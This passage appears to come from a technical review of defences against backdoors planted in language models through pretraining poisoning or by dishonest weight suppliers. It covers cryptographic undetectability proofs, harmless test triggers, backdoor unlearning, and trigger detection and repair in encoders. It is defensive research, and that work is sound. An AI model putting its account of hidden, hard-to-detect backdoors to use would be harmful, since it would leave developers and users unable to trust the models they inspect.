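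There is no trusted reference for a base model poisoned during pretraining. Subtracting the base would hide an inherited backdoor, as with Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights*, and the clean fine-tuned models used for comparison would contain the backdoor too.

Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run doesn't solve this, because an outsider's documents arrive throughout the run and the difference between an early checkpoint and a late one also includes nearly everything the model learned in between. Subtracting a separately pretrained model doesn't work either, since its parameters don't correspond one to one with those of the suspect. Subtraction suits a base made by further training an older one. If the older weights are public and trustworthy, a customer could examine what the later training added.

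### What theory rules out

The failures so far may mean only that current methods are poor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether any method could succeed. They considered a customer, such as a bank, that pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

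Their first result is that the supplier can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier, such that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The guarantee holds against a customer who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption that also underlies the security of much of the internet's traffic. These backdoors persist under further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning would not remove them.

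The second result is stronger but narrower. A supplier can run the agreed training method and tamper only with its random numbers, and no efficient test will tell the resulting model from a clean one, even if the customer has the full weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network built on random features, but not for a language model trained in the usual way. Their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar lists later work that extends results of this type to pretrained image networks and some deep networks.

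All of this concerns a supplier who controls the weights or the randomness. An outsider who publishes text controls neither, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not be undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related point. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using only a set $S$ of examples, some with the trigger and some without. A defender who has an equally large set of examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to recognize triggers:

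$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x\big),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the backdoor fires on $x$ and 0 otherwise. This copy makes mistakes no more often than the attacker's backdoor does. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of others, the copy is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A trigger rule too complex for the defender to learn is therefore also too complex for the attacker to teach. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed. When the secret rule was learnable, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

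The proof is of limited help to a developer because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar base model lacks. It also concerns only working out the rule behind a backdoor, and Kaneko explicitly leaves aside detecting a backdoor and removing it. For poison in pretraining data, rerunning the attacker's procedure could mean pretraining a model again. Cryptography does not rule out a defence against backdoors from poisoned web text, even if nobody has a good method yet, but a determined supplier of finished weights may be able to plant a backdoor that no inspection will find.

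### Harmless triggers as measuring instruments

A developer can't measure an unknown backdoor, but one option is to plant a harmless one and measure that. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, did this during pretraining with two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. Each trigger had 25,600 text samples, which began in ordinary English and switched after the trigger to French for one and German for the other. The finished model with 1.5 billion parameters changed language on more than 89% of triggered inputs, and the models with 8 and 24 billion did so on more than 98%.

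The team released the models so that other researchers could study pretraining poisoning without paying to pretrain their own, and several of the studies in this section depend on them. A developer could privately plant a few harmless triggers in its own base model and measure their attack success rates in every variant after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. These measurements would show how persistent a backdoor is under the developer's own recipes and give a direct estimate of $s$.

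The estimate depends on how closely the harmless backdoor resembles a malicious one. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples removed a language-switching backdoor almost completely, while a gibberish backdoor survived ordinary post-training in another study, so testing a single behaviour could make malicious backdoors seem easier or harder to remove than they are. It would be better to plant several backdoors, including one that makes an agent run a harmless but unusual command. Gaperon's 25,600 samples per trigger are about a hundred times the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor, and a backdoor planted with that many may be easier to find and harder to remove than a real one.

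Planted triggers can also show how far to trust a scanner. Imagine a developer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the base has a malicious backdoor, and whose scanner finds eight of ten planted triggers. If it finds nothing else, the chance of a malicious backdoor falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99} \approx 0.2\%.$$

If the scanner found 16% of triggers, like the methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the chance would fall only to 0.84%. Without planted triggers, the developer would not know which of the two situations applied.

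### Unlearning known backdoors to weaken unknown ones

A backdoor is straightforward to remove if the developer knows its trigger. The developer inserts the trigger into ordinary text without changing what follows, then trains the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. In June 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reported that removing one backdoor in this way can also weaken backdoors that the training did not target.

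The researchers worked with six base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight harmless backdoors, two of each of four kinds, which made the model change language, describe something in a positive or negative tone, write one fixed sentence, or write entirely in capitals or lower case. They planted these through continued pretraining, except for the two language backdoors in Gaperon, which were already there from its original pretraining. They then removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 updates on about 84 million tokens of web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples.

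In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training on the same sort of text without any triggers did not suppress it, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, however, still worked nearly every time after the researchers had removed backdoors of other kinds.

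The Gaperon results are the most relevant to a poisoned base model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either of the two language backdoors planted during pretraining also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, weakened both language backdoors. A developer might therefore weaken an attacker's backdoor, even one planted during pretraining, by planting other backdoors and then removing them, which the researchers compare to vaccination.

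They explain the effect by how each removal changes the model's activations on triggered text. For each component $\ell$ of the model, $d^{(\ell)}_i$ is the average change caused by removing backdoor $i$. The distance between two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell} \big|\,d^{(\ell)}_i - d^{(\ell)}_j\,\big|.$$

When the distance between two backdoors was small, removing one tended to suppress the other, and the suppression appeared suddenly once the distance fell below a certain level. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success rate was about 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. A developer can't use this measure to check on an attacker's backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

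The main reason for caution is that all eight triggers had the same form, three rare words inserted into normal text, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd insertions of that type. The researchers tried one different trigger, a row of emoji. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji one weakened the French one. Nobody has tested the method against a trigger made of ordinary text, like the file path that was so effective in Hu and colleagues' agents. The fixed-sentence result is also discouraging, because a malicious command is closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language.

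The removal itself cost little, but planting the backdoors first was sometimes expensive. These are scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model, 8 billion parameters | Original | After planting | After clean training | After removing one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5 to 69.8 |
| Llama | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1 to 62.7 |
| Gaperon | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5 to 49.9 |

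The researchers attribute the early drop to continued training on web text, not to the backdoors. This is plausible, especially since Gaperon improved, but they did not continue training an original model on the same text without backdoors, so the two causes can't be separated. A developer who planted the test backdoors during the original pretraining would avoid the extra training stage.

Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

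### Finding and cleaning backdoors in encoders

The most complete results, covering both detection and repair, come from older kinds of language model. Zhao and colleagues designed Patronus for poisoned encoders, which turn every text containing a trigger into nearly the same vector. Patronus searches the vocabulary for words with that effect, and confirms a candidate only if adding it to texts moves them far from their original vectors (a cosine similarity below 0.4) and brings different texts close together (above 0.9). The defender needs the weights and some ordinary text, but not poisoned examples or a clean copy of the model.

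Patronus identified nearly all of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. But the attacker had planted only about 53% of the words it flagged as triggers in the backdoored models. The rest also activated the backdoor's vectors, apparently as a side effect of planting several triggers at once. They resemble the substitute words found in larger models.

To repair a model, Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of training on the triggers they had found. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the triggers to the examples for one particular task and keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pretraining repairs the encoder itself. It pulls the vector of each triggered text towards that of the same text without the trigger, and uses a frozen copy of the model to keep ordinary texts where they were. These are the attack success rates for one attack on BERT:

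| Task | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | After adversarial fine-tuning | After adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 8.0% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Long film reviews | 9.3% | 99.7% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Offensive language | 30.9% | 100% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 91.4% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

(The rates for the unpoisoned model aren't zero because a classifier sometimes makes the attacker's preferred mistake by itself.)

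Most of the repaired models were about as safe as unpoisoned ones, although adversarial pretraining fell short on offensive language. Ordinary accuracy dropped by less than one point on every task under this attack, and by at most about two points under another. A thorough search for triggers took about an hour per model.

Adversarial pretraining is the more useful of the two for a shared base, since one repair covers every product later built from it. But Patronus depends on triggered texts having nearly identical vectors, and a backdoor learned from web text need not produce such vectors in a generative model. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only as a classifier and with the same kinds of attack. They planted all their backdoors by further training finished models, so Patronus has not been tested on a backdoor that came from poisoned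 pretraining data.

### Telling removal from suppression

A developer who has cleaned a base needs to know whether later training could bring the backdoor back, and a low ASR isn't enough to establish that. Zhao and colleagues tested two repairs. After adversarial fine-tuning, triggered texts still formed groups separate from clean texts, so the model still recognized the trigger and had only learned to give the right label anyway. After adversarial pretraining, triggered and clean texts mixed completely, which looks much more like removal. However, the researchers showed this mixing in a plot for one task and did not try to revive the backdoor.

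*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* uses a test backdoor that separates recognizing the trigger from acting on it. Its agents learn to write a fixed phrase when they recognize the trigger, and then carry out the planted task. If cleaning lowers the rate of the task but not of the phrase, the agent still recognizes the trigger but acts on it less often. A developer could add a similar harmless phrase to some planted backdoors and track both rates through post-training.

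Recognising the trigger doesn't prove that a backdoor is still dangerous. In *LLM Forensics*, some features detected the trigger without controlling the response, so a cleaned model might still detect the trigger but no longer act on it. The more convincing test is to train the cleaned model further and see whether the behaviour returns. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* measured its models straight after removal, without post-training them, so it is unknown whether the weakened backdoors would have come back.

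Developers can't run that test on an attacker's backdoor without its trigger, but they can run it on substitutes. A developer could plant ten harmless backdoors during pretraining, with triggers of several forms, including ordinary text, then train away five and leave the other five out of the cleaning. The second five stand in for the attacker's, and the developer tests for them in the cleaned base, after a trial SFT, and again in every finished variant. If all five disappear and stay gone under every post-training recipe, that is reasonable evidence that cleaning would also have removed an unknown backdoor of a similar kind. If even one returns in a single variant, the cleaning has probably only suppressed it, and another round of training may bring it back in the other variants too.
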